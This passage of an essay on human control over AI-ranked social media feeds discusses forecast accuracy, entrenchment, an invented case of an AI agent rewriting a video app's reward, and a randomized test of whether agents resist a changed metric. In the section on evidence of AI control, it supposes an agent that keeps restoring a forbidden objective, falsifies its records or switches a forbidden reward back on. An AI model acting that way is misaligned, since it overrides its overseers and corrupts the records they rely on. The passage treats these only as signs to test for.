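A forecaster can look skilled without having any skill. In a catalogue of website tests where the new design usually won, anyone who always bet on the new design would usually be right. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes an AI judge that was right in 25 of its 33 most confident predictions, or 76%. But the new design had won 31 of those 33 tests. Given how often the judge picked each design, chance alone would have produced 78% agreement, so its κ was about −0.1.

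Dooskin found that 15 human experts largely agreed with one another (κ = 0.53) but predicted the real winners no better than chance. A team's confidence in a new ranking, or agreement about it, is therefore poor evidence that the team can foresee its effects. These experts were judging web pages, so people who work on feeds every day may do better.

AI forecasts have since become much better. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) reports that a model called UX-1 correctly predicted the outcome of 267 of 318 website tests, or 84%. Always choosing the new page would have been right 43% of the time. If similar models worked for feeds, staff could reject many bad designs before any user saw them. They might then control a feed's effects better while understanding their causes less. To meet the tracing condition, someone would still have to know when the forecasts tend to fail.

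#### The cost of stopping

Rolling back last week's change is much easier than giving up a kind of system everyone has adapted to. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, calls this problem entrenchment and gives the example of cars, which are hard to give up now that laws and institutions have grown up around them. Creators, advertisers and political parties have similarly adapted to ranked feeds. A company that can restore an old reward overnight may still find it very hard to stop ranking by engagement. Kuilman suggests limiting how many users a platform may have, which would make later changes easier.

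### An invented case

Suppose a video app has 40 million daily users, and its owners judge it mainly by viewing time. An AI agent rewrites the ranking system's reward to give more weight to videos with many comments. Viewing time rises by 0.4% in a two-week test. Mara, the engineer who approves launches, releases the change to 95% of users and keeps 5% on the old reward. A month later, daily complaints have risen from 200 to 260 per million users.

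Mara first checks whether the new reward caused the extra complaints. Complaints from people on the old reward rose too, but only to 210, so the new reward accounts for about 50 of the 60 extra complaints. It increased viewing time, as the company intended, but it also increased complaints, which nobody wanted. Mara had predicted in writing that viewing time would rise and complaints would stay the same.

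The new reward is only a few lines long. When Mara reads it closely, she sees that it treats an angry comment the same as a friendly one. If she knew this at launch and accepted the risk, the bad decision can be traced to her. But if she assumed that the agent's builders had checked for quarrels, and they assumed that she would, nobody met the tracing condition.

The company restores the old reward, so it has changed the system for a good reason even though it loses the extra viewing time. The switch takes a day, but complaints fall only to 225 because some creators have learned that arguments get attention and continue to provoke them. Mara then shows a sample of users both feeds and explains what each one rewards. Two thirds prefer the old one. A regulator could confirm all this from the company's records, but outsiders without access to them would know only that complaints rose and then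 fell.

People at this company controlled the reward, even if they used that control badly for a month. They could use it better by following the advice of Baum and colleagues and telling the agent to stop and ask whenever complaints rise by more than 5%.

Now suppose Mara forbids the agent to reward comments, so it rewards repeat viewings instead. This promotes the same quarrels, because people rewatch them, and complaints return to 260. The company is still telling the agent to increase viewing time, even though the agent may seem to be resisting Mara. If the quarrels disappear once the owners choose a better metric, people were in control all along and had set a bad objective.

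### What would show that AI is in control

Harmful results aren't enough to show that AI controls a feed, because people can cause harm through carelessness or greed. Executives who know about a problem and decide that fixing it would cost too much are controlling the feed badly, and so are executives who never look for problems.

Failed attempts to fix a feed aren't enough to show that the AI controls it. If every change had unpredictable effects, the company would have lost control without the AI gaining it, just as a driver who skids on ice loses control without the car taking over.

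Better evidence that humans lack control would be a feed that kept returning to the same outcome, by different routes, after people with enough authority and skill had seriously tried to change it. Investigators would have to rule out the company's objective, its users' tastes and its competitors as explanations. At Mara's company, for example, the owners might replace viewing time with a measure of satisfaction, but the agent might keep writing rewards that increase viewing time. The evidence would be stronger still if the agent falsified its records or switched a forbidden reward back on.

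The company could test this by dividing its users at random into four groups:

| | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the reward | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Agents write the reward | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If people control the agents, both groups given the new metric, one run by agents and one by engineers, should move towards it. If only the agent-run group keeps drifting back to the old aim, the agents are the likely cause. If both drift back, the cause is more likely to be something the groups share, such as users' tastes or what creators post.

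Published accounts of feeds don't describe anything like this. The sleep-reminder campaign in China comes closest, because the ranking system undid what its owner was trying to do. But the company made only one mild attempt and didn't change the system's objective.

### Is the standard too weak or too demanding?

Some will find the standard too weak because tracing needs only one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility, so a company could appoint a scapegoat. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues rule this out by requiring that responsibility never exceed a person's authority and ability, which means a company can't make an employee answer for a launch they had no power to stop.

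Kuilman thinks knowledge and causation alone can't settle who is responsible, because designers can't foresee everything users will do. Society also needs rules that assign responsibility. Kuilman suggests that those who profit from a technology's influence on its users are mainly responsible for that influence. For a feed, that would usually be the company.

An owner with terrible aims can still be in control by this standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and judging control separately from aims is useful. If an owner deliberately promotes lies, the remedy is to limit the owner's power, but replacing the owner won't help if nobody can stop the system from promoting lies.

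Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for an understanding of what a system can do and what its effects may be. Others will find this standard too demanding, because no one can explain every parameter of a neural network and a newspaper editor can't forecast how a headline will affect an election, but it requires much less than a full account of the system's calculations. Control can also come in degrees. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, applies tracking and tracing to scientific research and argues that control grows as a system meets each condition more fully. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* also treats tracking as a matter of degree.

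Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that how much control is enough depends on the setting, so a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. By the same reasoning, a feed for 13-year-olds should meet a higher standard than a feed of woodworking videos for adults. Platforms and their critics will disagree about the exact standard, and they should settle it before they see the results. A regulator could require, for example, that engineers be able to restore an earlier ranking within a day and predict complaints better than chance.

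A strict standard for human control need not require designers to identify every relevant reason in advance. Kuilman argues that they can't, and recommends giving people ways to challenge a system throughout its life. On a social media platform, this would mean a complaints process that reaches someone with the authority to change the ranking.
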